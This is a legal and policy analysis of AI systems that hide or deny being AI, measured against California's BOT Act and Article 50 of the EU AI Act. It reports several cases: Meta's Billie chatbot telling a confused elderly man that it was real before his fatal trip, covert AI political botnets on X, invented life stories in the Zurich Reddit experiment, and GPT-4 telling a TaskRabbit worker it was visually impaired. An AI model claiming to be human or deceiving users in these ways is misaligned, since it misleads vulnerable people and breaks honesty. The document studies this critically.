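Experience with AI might eventually help the average person recognize AI voices, but the evidence is inconsistent. In the test by Li and colleagues, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. Jones and Bergen found that how often judges used chatbots had no consistent effect on their accuracy. Even the listeners who knew AI best, and were listening for it, got about one answer in five wrong in the test by Li and colleagues.

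A vendor that wanted to rely on the exception would need a different experiment. It would have to telephone people who do not expect a machine, leave out the notice and, before mentioning AI, ask them whom they had spoken to. Researchers may do this in the EU with a system that serves only scientific research, and the European Commission gives almost exactly this study as an example. A vendor has less freedom with its own product, because the AI Act's exclusion for testing before launch does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Running the experiment on a shop's actual callers could therefore breach the duty to inform them.

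## A companion chatbot labelled as AI that says it is real

The furniture shops in the earlier cases gave customers no notice. Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie" carried AI labels, but when a confused user asked whether it was real, it said it was. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and interviews with the user's family.

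Thongbue Wongbandue, known to his friends as Bue, was a 76-year-old former chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the focus he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his neighbourhood. His wife Linda booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

### What the chat showed

Meta launched the original Billie in autumn 2023 with the likeness of Kendall Jenner, a model and television personality. It withdrew that persona within a year but left a variant on Facebook Messenger, with a picture of another dark-haired woman. Bue's first message to it was the letter "T", apparently a typing error. The whole exchange is about a thousand words long.

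The chat opened with the notice "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen, but "AI" stayed under the name in smaller type. The profile picture had a blue check mark beside it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. A user who knew nothing about Billie could easily take the mark to mean that the woman in the picture was real.

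Bue told the chatbot that he had suffered a stroke and was confused. According to Horwitz, Bue never asked for romantic role-play, but the chatbot professed feelings for him and proposed a meeting. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and later gave him a New York address and a door code. On 25 March his family hid his phone and called the police, but could not keep him at home. He fell near a car park while hurrying to the train and died three days later.

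Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it lets chatbots claim to be real people. It said only that Billie was not Jenner and did not purport to be. Its internal content standards, a document of more than 200 pages, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing to meet. After Horwitz asked about the document, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role-play with children but kept those that allowed it with adults. Four months after Bue's death, Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

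The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the death directly to the chatbot's deception. The entry relies on press reports, so it adds no independent evidence. The family does not appear to have sued. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Meta and several other companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, but it asked mainly about children and teenagers.

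### Neither a sale nor a vote

The BOT Act protects people in California, so it did not protect Bue. If he had lived in Sacramento, some of the Act's requirements would have been easier to meet than in Anna's case. A Messenger profile is plainly an online account, whereas a chat window on a shop's website may not be. But the claim would still fail, regardless of Meta's intent, because Billie offered nothing for sale and its messages had nothing to do with an election.

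A prosecutor could argue that the relevant sale is Meta's sale of advertising. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that social media companies have long encouraged people to spend more time on their services to earn more from advertising. The Act does not expressly require the deceived person to be the buyer. But the deception must serve to "incentivize" a purchase, and one man's chat gives an advertiser hardly any reason to buy. If so slight an incentive were enough, the Act's commercial limit would exclude almost no bot on a free site that carries advertisements.

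Linda had feared that a scammer was luring her husband to the city to rob him. The BOT Act would not have covered that either, because a robbery is not a commercial transaction, though criminal laws would apply to the robber.

### A label that the bot contradicts

Suppose a Californian company sells a companion chatbot for $20 a month. After 50 free messages, the bot writes that it is a real woman waiting in her apartment and can keep talking only if the user subscribes. The company scripted this message to sell subscriptions. The intent and the sale are now present. The company also deceives the user about content, even on the narrow reading, because there is no apartment. The chat carries the same labels as Billie's, so the company relies on the disclosure defence.

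Its lawyers would point out that nothing in the Act removes this defence if the bot later claims to be human. They could add that in 2018 the Legislature dropped its detailed rules for notices, so a court should not invent a condition.

The prosecutor would reply that the notice must be "reasonably designed to inform" the user. This company designed both the label and its denial, and the denial is more noticeable because it comes later and answers the user's own question, in the same large type as the rest of the conversation.

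Advertising law supports the prosecutor. Under the FTC's 2013 guidance on online disclosures, a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot cure a false one. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), a federal appeals court applied California consumer law to a package of fruit snacks that pictured fruits the product did not contain. The ingredient list was accurate, but the court did not expect shoppers to check it for corrections to the front of the box. A user who has directly asked a chatbot whether it is real has even more reason to believe its answer over a small "AI" label under its name.

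The defence should therefore fail if the company scripted the denial. The outcome is less clear if the language model produced the denial unprompted, since the company may have designed an honest notice. A court could avoid the issue by finding that the labels were never conspicuous, because one disappeared almost at once and the other sat near a mark of authenticity.

### What the European duty requires after the first notice

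If Bue had lived in Dublin and used Billie after 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) would have applied even if no sale was involved. The European Commission lists AI companions among the systems the provision covers. Meta created this persona itself, so Meta would be the provider.

Meta could argue that its notice was enough, because it appeared at the first interaction and one prominent notice is usually sufficient. But under the guidelines, information is not clear if people can easily miss it in normal use. The permanent "AI" label helps Meta's case, but the check mark beside a woman's face weakens it. The guidelines set further expectations for companion chatbots and for chatbots used by vulnerable people, and some of these have more support in the Act than others.

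| Expectation | What happened in Billie's chat | Support in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at first contact | It appeared, then scrolled away | Express |
| No denial of being AI | Billie claimed to be real | Strong |
| Disclosure when the user asks | Bue asked repeatedly and got a false answer | Fairly strong |
| Disclosure when the user seems confused | Bue described his confusion and got no correction | Moderate |
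| Periodic reminders | The small "AI" label stayed, but Horwitz mentions no repeated notice | Weak |

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems so that people "are informed" that they are interacting with AI. This could mean that providers only have to tell people, in which case a good notice fulfils the duty. It could also mean that people must remain aware, in which case the duty lasts as long as the conversation. The European Commission takes the second view when it asks for "continued user awareness".

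A chatbot's denial that it is AI fails on both readings. A system that displays a notice and then contradicts it has not given the clear information that Article 50(5) requires. Billie's answer would therefore probably breach the Act even if a court disregarded the guidelines.

An evasive answer is harder to judge. If Billie had replied to Bue's question with a joke, she would not have contradicted the opening notice, and a provider that favours the first reading could say that it had already informed him. But someone who asks whether the chatbot is real has shown that the notice did not work for him. A system that ignores this is hard to describe as designed to inform people, so the text gives reasonable support to the duty to answer.

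The expectation about confused users goes further, because the system has to infer from the conversation what a user believes. A provider could object that the Act does not require it to monitor what its users understand. That objection has some force when the signs of confusion are faint, but Bue's were not faint.

Periodic reminders have the least support because the Act sets no interval. American legislatures that wanted reminders wrote them into their laws. Horwitz reports that New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes the periodic notice that California now requires from companion chatbots under SB 243. A European authority would find it easier to fine a provider because its chatbot falsely said it was real than because it failed to repeat a notice.

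Even a perfect notice would not make Billie lawful in every respect, because under the guidelines a system that complies with Article 50 can still be prohibited by the Act. Article 5 bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability if the objective or the effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because of the words "or the effect", an authority need not prove that Meta intended to distort Bue's behaviour. Meta could still deny that Billie exploited his condition, because the chatbot flirted in much the same way with a healthy reporter.

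### The average person and this person

Meta would gain little from arguing that Billie was obviously a machine. Its picture and flirting suggested a woman, and it had insisted that it was real. Since Meta gave a notice, the more important issue is whom that notice had to inform.

Bue's family shows how much readers can differ. When they opened his Messenger inbox after the fall, his daughter Julie saw at once that Billie was an AI and told her mother, Linda, who asked, "It's a what?" Linda was a retired nurse, and Horwitz reports no impairment in her case. Julie resembles the reasonably well-informed person of EU consumer law, for whom the label was probably enough. Linda needed plainer words, such as "This is a computer program. There is no woman here." Bue might have read that notice and still believed Billie when the chatbot contradicted it.

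A notice written for an audience that includes vulnerable people would work for someone like Linda. Messenger is open to the general public, so Meta would have to write a notice that elderly users can understand, and the abbreviation "AI" alone may not be enough. But Meta would still be writing the notice in advance for a group, and Bue was more confused than a typical 76-year-old. An even simpler notice would help some people in his condition but not others.

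The expectation about confusion comes closer to protecting him, because it depends on what the exchanges reveal about "that person". In this respect the guidelines move from the likely impression of an average user towards what a particular user actually believes. Companies usually cannot know what each customer believes, but this user had told the company's own system what he believed.

Julie believes her father would probably have been deterred if Billie had not claimed to be real. That is plausible, since he kept asking and had suggested taking things more slowly. He might also have forgotten a truthful answer, or set out anyway.

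California's general consumer law protects someone in Bue's position less. Under *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble*, courts adopt a vulnerable group's viewpoint only when a business targets that group. Meta offered Billie to everyone, so a court would normally ask how a reasonable consumer would understand the chat. Billie's false answer would help a plaintiff even under that test, but Bue's stroke would not lower the standard.

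### Software that claims to have feelings

Bue mistakenly believed that Billie was a person, but many people who use companion chatbots know they are talking to a machine. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation of human empathy. One explained that users can know this and still find it comforting.

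Someone can know that a companion is software and still believe that it loves or suffers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of 19 people, all of whom misjudged whether their chatbot was sentient. One person wrote that the chatbot was as self-aware as they were "as a human". That person had evidently not mistaken it for a human, so a reminder that it was AI would not have corrected the belief. The sample consists of people caught up in delusions, so it does not show how common such beliefs are among ordinary users.

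The chatbots contributed to these beliefs. In all but one participant's logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. It was 3.9 times more likely to do so in the three messages after a user had expressed romantic interest. *Generative Confidants* (2026) found similar claims in less extreme settings. In transcripts from people who used generative AI for emotional support, the AI regularly claimed to be present and to have feelings, telling one person, "I feel this in my bones."

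Some companions also express needs. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described a companion that constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it. Participants in that study came to feel responsible for their companions' emotional well-being, which could matter to a company that wants them to keep paying.

The apps' design can strengthen these impressions. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, used five popular companion apps, first without paying and then as subscribers. They also left each app unused for 4 and then 25 hours to see what notifications it would send. All five had a highly human-like design. Replika displays its character in a furnished room, and features such as its diary add to the illusion that the character stays active while the app is closed. On Linky, unprompted messages arrived from senders who might have been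 people or AI characters, so a user who knew that her own companion was an AI could still be unsure whether the other senders were.

Both chatbot laws do little to restrict false claims about feelings. Suppose the $20 companion carries a large, permanent notice that it is a bot and never claims to be human. When the subscription is about to end, it writes that it has cried all night and begs the user to renew. The company is using a false statement to make a sale, but it has not misled the user about the bot's artificial identity, and the BOT Act's disclosure defence would protect it anyway. The company also satisfies Article 50(1), because the user knows that she is dealing with AI. The plea may lead her to trust the system too much, but the European duty is only to disclose that it is AI.

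General consumer law could cover some of these statements. A regulator can check whether an app stores what a user told it, so "I remember your birthday" may be true. If the companion says it thought about the user all day, the regulator can check the company's records for any program that ran between the two chats. "I love you" is much harder to litigate. The company would be unlikely to argue that its product is in love, but the regulator would still have to show that the average consumer is likely to believe the statement and make a different decision about the subscription as a result. The interviews on empathy suggest that many users would not believe it.

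This also complicates measuring whether people are misled. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) asked participants how conscious AI assistants seem and, separately, whether they actually are conscious. A person can rate an assistant as seeming very conscious while doubting that it is. A legal test based on what a typical user believes would count only her answer about whether it is conscious, even if the appearance alone is enough to make her renew.

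### Whether reminders help

Laws that require reminders assume that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they are repeatedly reminded that it isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper of February 2026, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They cite several studies in which people formed strong attachments to companions they knew were not human. They argue that a reminder might even strengthen the bond, since some people confide in a chatbot because a machine will not judge them or gossip, and confiding brings people closer.

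They also warn that reminders could cause distress. Someone who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness may feel lonelier when reminded that their only source of support is not a person. The researchers fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to join the chatbot in its world. They do not reject reminders altogether, but they want research on when a system should send them.

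The paper makes an argument without running an experiment, and no trial appears to have tested reminders on companion users. The first part of the argument has good support, since the interviews on empathy also found people who understood what the chatbot was and took comfort from it. The British experiment with a persuasive chatbot also supports it, because a label changed little among people who already knew. The evidence for harm is weaker, consisting mostly of inferences from how isolated users describe their feelings. A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning companion users to no reminders, reminders at fixed intervals, or reminders only after signs of confusion, and then tracking their loneliness and use.

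Laestadius limits her claim to people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and Bue was not one of them. Reminders at fixed intervals also fit his case poorly. A person can read a thousand words in about five minutes, so a reminder due after three hours of conversation might never have appeared while he was chatting with Billie. A rule requiring the chatbot to answer truthfully would have applied each time he asked whether it was real.

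## Automated accounts that argue about politics under false identities

A duty to answer truthfully helps only people who suspect they are talking to a machine and ask. For four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum and reported that no user voiced that suspicion. Earlier in 2024, before the US presidential election, a network of accounts with AI-written posts posed as ordinary voters on X. In both cases, the people responsible deliberately hid their use of AI. Article 50(1) did not yet apply, so applying it to either case is hypothetical.

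### Invented voters on X

In *Digital Yard Signs*, a report from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified at least 686 accounts in the network on X. The accounts had posted more than 130,000 times since 23 January 2024. Each had an invented first and last name, and many had profile pictures showing Donald Trump, a traditional family, a Christian symbol or a military scene. The few biographies included "Girl Mom :)" and "Christ is King!"

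The accounts only replied to other people's posts, and they never responded when someone answered them. A reply appears in the thread below the original post, so people see it even if the account has no genuine followers. The average account had 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. By mid-September the network had received 5,584 reposts and likes, about one for every 23 posts. But a typical post got several dozen views. At 30 views each, the total would be almost four million.

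The network supported Trump and attacked four Democratic senators who were up for re-election. It also took sides in two Republican primaries, and both candidates it supported lost. Many of its other posts were about sport, probably to make the accounts look authentic.

The posts sometimes revealed that a language model had written them. In May, one account posted a message to Senator Sherrod Brown that identified the writer as a language model trained by OpenAI. In June the network switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions. Its posts then sometimes included notes about the model's instructions, such as one stating that the user wanted "a response from a right-wing perspective".

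Linvill and Warren could not establish who ran the network. They thought it was too large and too skilfully made for a lone enthusiast, while its choice of targets did not suggest a foreign state. X removed many of the accounts after NBC News asked about them but gave no explanation, according to *США*, a summary of the NBC report by the news agency Adnkronos. Linvill said in Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that AI-powered posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters. Failure to sway voters would not matter under the BOT Act, which also covers unsuccessful attempts.

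### Invented life stories on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unpublished draft, describes how they commented on 1,061 posts there between November 2024 and March 2025.

A language model first removed posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three methods:

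- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.

For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, and another model chose among them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a delay of ten minutes to three hours.

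Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for comments by human users. These rates come from 478 posts, after the researchers excluded 583 that had since been deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8%, which is still well above the human rate. No journal has reviewed the study.

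The draft does not mention that some accounts invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several accounts, including one that posed as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and another as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The experiment didn't compare comments with and without such stories, so it can't show whether the stories made the arguments more persuasive. It also didn't test comments labelled as AI.

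The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told its 3.8 million users in late April. According to the moderators' statement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the University of Zurich's ethics commission. The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first it defended publication, arguing that the study yielded important insights and posed minimal risks.

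The university later told Ho (2025) that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Its ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The university also said that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that none of its researchers or students took part (Swissinfo, *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). The researchers eventually apologised, and Reddit announced formal legal demands against them.

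### What each operation lacks under the BOT Act

Some of the people who read these posts were almost certainly in California. Assuming so, the two operations meet different parts of the prohibition.

| Requirement | X network | Reddit experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Automated account | Probably | Probably, although researchers say they reviewed every comment |
| Intent to mislead about identity | Yes | Yes, by the researchers' own admission |
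| Deception about content | Doubtful on the narrow reading | Yes |
| Aim of a sale or a vote | A vote, at least in the posts about candidates | Neither |

The X network comes close to what the California Legislature had in mind when it referred to influencing "a vote in an election". Somebody gave hundreds of bots human names and had them campaign for candidates. The sports posts are further evidence of intent, since they helped the candidates only by making the accounts look real. The notes that Dolphin added by mistake revealed the software, but they would not give the operator a disclosure defence. That defence requires a notice that is "reasonably designed to inform", and the operator had not designed the notes to inform anyone.

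Deception about content is harder to prove. Linvill and Warren found that the posts mainly offered opinions and rarely stated outright falsehoods. They compare the posts to yard signs, which suggest to passersby that a candidate has many supporters. The posts gave the false impression that hundreds of separate citizens held these opinions. On the narrow reading of "content", this deceived readers about who was speaking, and the operator could argue that the message itself was no more false than any other campaign slogan.

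A prosecutor could search the 130,000 posts for false statements about more than the bot's identity, such as "I'm a mother of two and I'm voting for Trump." The few outright falsehoods would also help the case if the operator knew they were false. For the remaining posts, the case depends on the broad reading.

The operator could also dispute whom the bots were communicating with. The reply to Senator Brown was addressed to him, but the operator wanted voters to see it. The prosecutor would have to argue that a public reply communicates with everyone who reads it. That seems reasonable on a site where people mainly read strangers' posts, though a court might find it unconvincing because the Act refers to "another person".

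The Reddit experiment clearly deceived readers about content, because the man whose experience at 15 was offered as a reason to accept the argument did not exist. The researchers also admitted that they deliberately concealed the AI because disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that admission is strong evidence of intent.

But the researchers wanted to measure persuasion, and they had nothing to sell and no candidate to support. Their filter would also have removed most posts about the 2024 campaign, because discussing it required knowledge of recent events. A comment about immigration or policing might have influenced how somebody later voted, but the BOT Act prohibits influencing votes only when that is the aim. The experiment would therefore not have violated it.

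Human review of the comments also raises doubt about whether these accounts were bots. The researchers could argue that a comment a person had approved was partly that person's work. The prosecutor would quote the researchers' message telling the moderators that they "did not write any comments" themselves. The prosecutor has the better argument, since approving a text contributes little compared with writing it, but the statute does not say how much a person must do for an account not to be a bot.

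### Where an election ends and an issue begins

Voters in California decide on proposed laws as well as candidates, so a bot that argues about rent control can aim to influence a vote in an election if a rent control measure is on the ballot. If the same proposal is a bill in the state legislature, the lawmakers' vote on it is not a vote in an election.

A later network on X shows how much political activity takes place outside campaigns. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports on more than 1,360 fake accounts that promoted the administration's agenda over ten months. Clemson's researchers and Alethea detected the network first. A quarter of its posts appeared at more than 200 words per minute, which is too fast for a person. This speed suggests automation. It does not prove that AI wrote the posts, but the BOT Act does not require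 AI.

In Ohio these accounts opposed a bill on online gambling and praised the secretary of state, Frank LaRose, whom the 2024 network had supported in a Senate primary. If they had done the same in California, the gambling posts would fall outside the Act because they were aimed at legislators. The praise is harder to classify because it might have been preparation for the official's next campaign. A prosecutor would need evidence of that plan, and the timing of the posts would provide none in a year without an election.

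The closest recent example with AI-generated material also concerns a policy issue. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* (2026) describes 200 suspected Chinese accounts whose posts blamed AI data centres for higher electricity prices. The posts used illustrations and talking points made with OpenAI's tools. It is unclear whether software also ran the accounts. Even if it did, the BOT Act would not apply, because the accounts were trying to influence a debate about energy policy rather than a vote. If Californians were about to vote on a measure to limit data centres, the same cartoons could be used to influence that vote.

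The 2024 network mixed the two kinds of persuasion. In May its accounts attacked the World Health Organization's pandemic treaty, which was not on any ballot. But the same posts also attacked three of the Democratic senators over the treaty, six months before they faced re-election. One leaked instruction told the model to urge people to oppose the treaty and did not mention voting. Another post, about "the left's agenda", carried the hashtag #VoteRedToSaveAmerica.

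Courts have faced a similar problem with campaign advertising. *Federal Election Commission v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007) concerned broadcast advertisements that urged people to contact two senators about judicial nominations, shortly before one of the senators stood for re-election. The controlling opinion in the US Supreme Court rejected a test based on the speaker's intent. It held that the law could treat such an advertisement as electioneering only if it had no reasonable interpretation other than as an appeal to vote for or against a specific candidate.

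If a court applied that test to the bots, posts that only told readers to oppose the treaty would fall outside the BOT Act. The Act's wording suggests a different approach, because "in order to" refers to the operator's aim. A prosecutor could then use the choice of senators and the closeness of the election as evidence of that aim, even if the posts never mentioned voting. This reading covers more disguised campaigning, but it makes the result depend on the private plans of an operator the prosecutor may never find.

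### When nobody knows who runs the accounts

In California, a prosecutor who does not know the operator's name can still open a case against an unnamed defendant and demand account records from the platform. A few of the 2024 accounts had the blue check mark that X gives to paying subscribers, so X may have had payment records for them. But an operator can pay with someone else's card or work from a country that will not cooperate.

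The platform would not be liable merely for carrying the posts. The duty to act on reported bots, which the Legislature dropped from the 2018 bill, would have helped because it did not depend on finding the operator. In 2024 X acted only after a journalist inquired.

Generative AI also makes it harder to infer who is behind a network from its size. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) reports that Elise Thomas, a disinformation researcher, found at least several dozen more pro-Trump accounts on X, some of which had also posted messages identifying themselves as AI. Thomas believed the network could be almost entirely automated and one person could easily have run it. A single operator leaves much less to investigate than a troll farm with wages, offices and dozens of current and former staff.

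People run other fake accounts by hand, which exposes a different gap in the BOT Act. The intent to deceive would be just as clear as with a bot, but these accounts are not automated. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the monitoring company Cyabra studied about 168,000 accounts that discussed six campaigns in five states. It classified about 19,300 as fake or coordinated, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). Cyabra's vice president said that real people ran some of these profiles while posing as local residents. The company could not establish where the networks came from or whether they had changed any votes. It also attributed 99.8% of views on X to real users, so the number of fake accounts is a poor measure of their influence.

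The Zurich researchers are anonymous to the public, but a court could require their university to identify them. The obstacle to applying the BOT Act is therefore the experiment's purpose rather than the researchers' anonymity. Reddit did not need their names to act. The researchers told users that they had tried to launch 34 accounts and that 21 had been shadow-banned within two weeks, which made them invisible to other users. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI content whatever its purpose, so the moderators could lock all the remaining comments without proving intent.

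### The provider of a covert bot

The European Commission lists AI bots on social networks among the systems covered by Article 50(1). The 2024 network targeted American voters, and a European regulator would probably treat any readers in the EU as incidental. If someone built a copy to post in French before France's 2027 presidential election, the operator's political aim would be irrelevant. The operator also could not credibly claim that the accounts were obviously AI, because they would have human names and family photographs.

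A single exchange can count as an interaction, though the operator might argue that accounts that post one reply and then fall silent do not interact with anyone. The user's post serves as the prompt, even though the user did not mean to address a machine, and the bot tailors its reply to that post. The listing of social media bots also supports applying the duty. People who only read the thread have a weaker claim to disclosure because they have not exchanged anything with the bot, but a notice inside the reply would inform them too.

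This network's operator is probably the provider, because it combined a language model with instructions, fake profiles and posting software. The company that made the model does not have the Article 50(1) duty merely because someone built a bot with it. A platform that only distributes other people's content is neither the provider nor the deployer.

The definition of a provider covers someone who puts a system into service "under its own name or trademark". Read literally, it might not include a covert operator that puts its system into service under 686 false names and hides its own. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, because it would let operators avoid the duty to disclose the AI by hiding their identity. But even if the definition includes the operator, an authority has to find the operator before it can impose a fine.

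If the operator instead rents its bots from a company that sells them openly, that company is the provider and must build in the notice, whoever its customers are. An authority can find the company through its website and require a change that affects every customer. Article 50(1) is therefore more useful against commercial suppliers than against operators who build their own bots from freely available parts.

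Article 50(4) also requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text that has had human review or editorial control is exempt if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. In an anonymous network, nobody takes that responsibility. But the rule does not cover purely personal, non-professional use of AI, so a hobbyist who runs a political botnet alone might escape it. The hobbyist would still have the provider's duty under Article 50(1) for a system he built himself.

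A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, including those from fake and automated accounts. A regulator can enforce that duty against a platform such as X without identifying who runs a particular network of accounts.

### A system built only for research

If the Reddit experiment took place today with users in the EU, the researchers' base in Switzerland would not by itself keep them outside the AI Act. The accounts would create a false impression, since users would take an invented man's memories for real ones. But Article 50(1) would probably still not apply, because the Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

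The commercial models behind the experiment had many other uses, but the researchers built the system around them, including its random assignment, profiling and tournament, specifically for this study. The European Commission also applies the exclusion to a system's outputs, so the comments would not lose the exclusion merely because they appeared on a public forum.

The Act's limit on tests in real-world conditions, which are not exempt, probably does not affect the Zurich researchers. That limit is part of the separate exclusion for testing before launch. The Act also defines real-world testing as checking whether a system meets the Act's own requirements, and the researchers were studying how people respond to arguments.

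Breaking the forum's rules would not remove the research exclusion either. Under the guidelines, research ethics and data protection law still apply, so researchers can be exempt from the duty to disclose AI and still break other rules. The most obvious problem in this case is the profiling of users. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about possible violations, though she had not opened a formal investigation.

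The research exclusion makes purpose relevant to the European rule, where it otherwise doesn't matter. If a political consultant posted the same comments both to study persuasion and to help a candidate, the duty would apply because research would not be the sole purpose. To establish this, an authority would have to examine the consultant's plans and messages, much as a Californian prosecutor does. The researchers' institution would matter less, although an approved protocol and a registered study plan are good evidence that research was the aim, and the Zurich team had both.

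### A person who approves the comment

The researchers might also have an argument based on Article 50(1), which covers direct interaction. The European Commission does not require disclosure for AI outputs that humans, as the main interlocutors, have "properly reviewed and sent".

There is fairly good evidence that some review took place. According to the draft, a researcher checked all the generated comments. The team told the moderators that it had manually reviewed each comment it posted, and said on Reddit that the checks came before posting. The workload was manageable, at about 15 comments a day (1,783 over four months). But the draft's step-by-step diagram shows no human check between the tournament and the post, and nobody outside the team appears to have confirmed the claim.

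Even if the researchers read every comment, they would probably not meet the rest of the test. A semi-automated account posted the comments, and the researchers were checking them for harmful content. They were also not the main interlocutors. An employee who sends an AI draft under her own name can answer for what it says, but the researcher who approved the story about statutory rape was not the man in the story, and the user had no way of knowing that the researcher existed.

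This boundary matters more for covert operators who cannot claim to be doing research. Thomas thought that nobody was reading her network's posts before they went out, but an operator could cheaply hire someone to read them. On its busier days the 2024 network posted a little over 1,000 replies about the presidential race. At 15 seconds each, one person could glance at 1,000 replies and press "send" in just over four hours. If that counted as proper review by the main interlocutor, one part-time employee could take the operation outside Article 50(1), and the operator could cite the same review in California to argue that the accounts were not bots.

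## An AI agent that says it is human without being told to

The people behind the Reddit and X accounts chose to hide that software was writing for them, but an AI agent can also claim to be human without being told to. The best-known case comes from tests of early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, before its release in March 2023.

### A gig worker's question

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that was checking whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without help. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. It asked him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot that couldn't solve it. The model, which was instructed to reason out loud, wrote "I should not reveal that I am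 a robot". It then told him it had a vision impairment.

The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that OpenAI's summary leaves out most of the human help. Researchers told the model to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 and the fake name "Mary Brown". The model had no browsing tool yet, so a researcher carried out its clicks and described the results in text. When the model got stuck and planned to pass a puzzle to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

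Nobody told the model how to answer the worker's question. It wrote both its reasoning and its excuse. The worker then sent the solution, but the puzzle had timed out and the researcher ended the test. ARC found these early versions of the model ineffective at acquiring resources and copying themselves. The episode shows that a model could invent a human identity once people had given it a goal and a false name, but one transcript can't show how often this happens.

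The behaviour did not end with GPT-4, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents had used fake identities.

### How often models admit to being AI

*RealityTest* (2026) has since measured how often models disclose that they are AI. For this study, the AI Security Institute collected 3,152 questions from about 750 people in five languages. It gave 17 text models and six speech models roles such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, with no instructions about disclosure, and then asked them those of the questions that directly raised whether they were AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was AI in 92% of its answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 86%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 13%.

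The researchers counted evasive answers, as well as claims to be human, as failures to disclose, so a low score does not mean that a model usually claimed to be human. The wording of the question explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did (26% against 18% for text). Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI less than half the time on some questions. A shop therefore learns little about what its chatbot will tell customers by asking it "Are you a bot?" a few times, even if the chatbot answers honestly.

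In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked sixteen models with publicly available weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) indirect questions, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being AI in nearly every answer. When the instructions described the model as a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, they did so in only 24% of answers, and some models recounted medical training they never had. These instructions assigned a human biography, so the models were partly doing as they were told. Diep does not claim that they intended to deceive.

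*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested three commercial models under instructions that required a human persona. The researchers asked each model five questions, 20 times each, and none of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

| Instructions to the model | Question | Answers that disclosed the AI | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or to be an AI assistant | How it acquired its expertise | 99.8–99.9% | Diep |
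| Act as one of four human professionals | How it acquired its expertise | 36.2% on average | Diep |
| Play a role, with no mention of disclosure | Direct | 8–92% in text, 10–57% in speech | *RealityTest* |
| Play a role and never say you are AI | Direct | 3–27%, among the best models | *RealityTest* |
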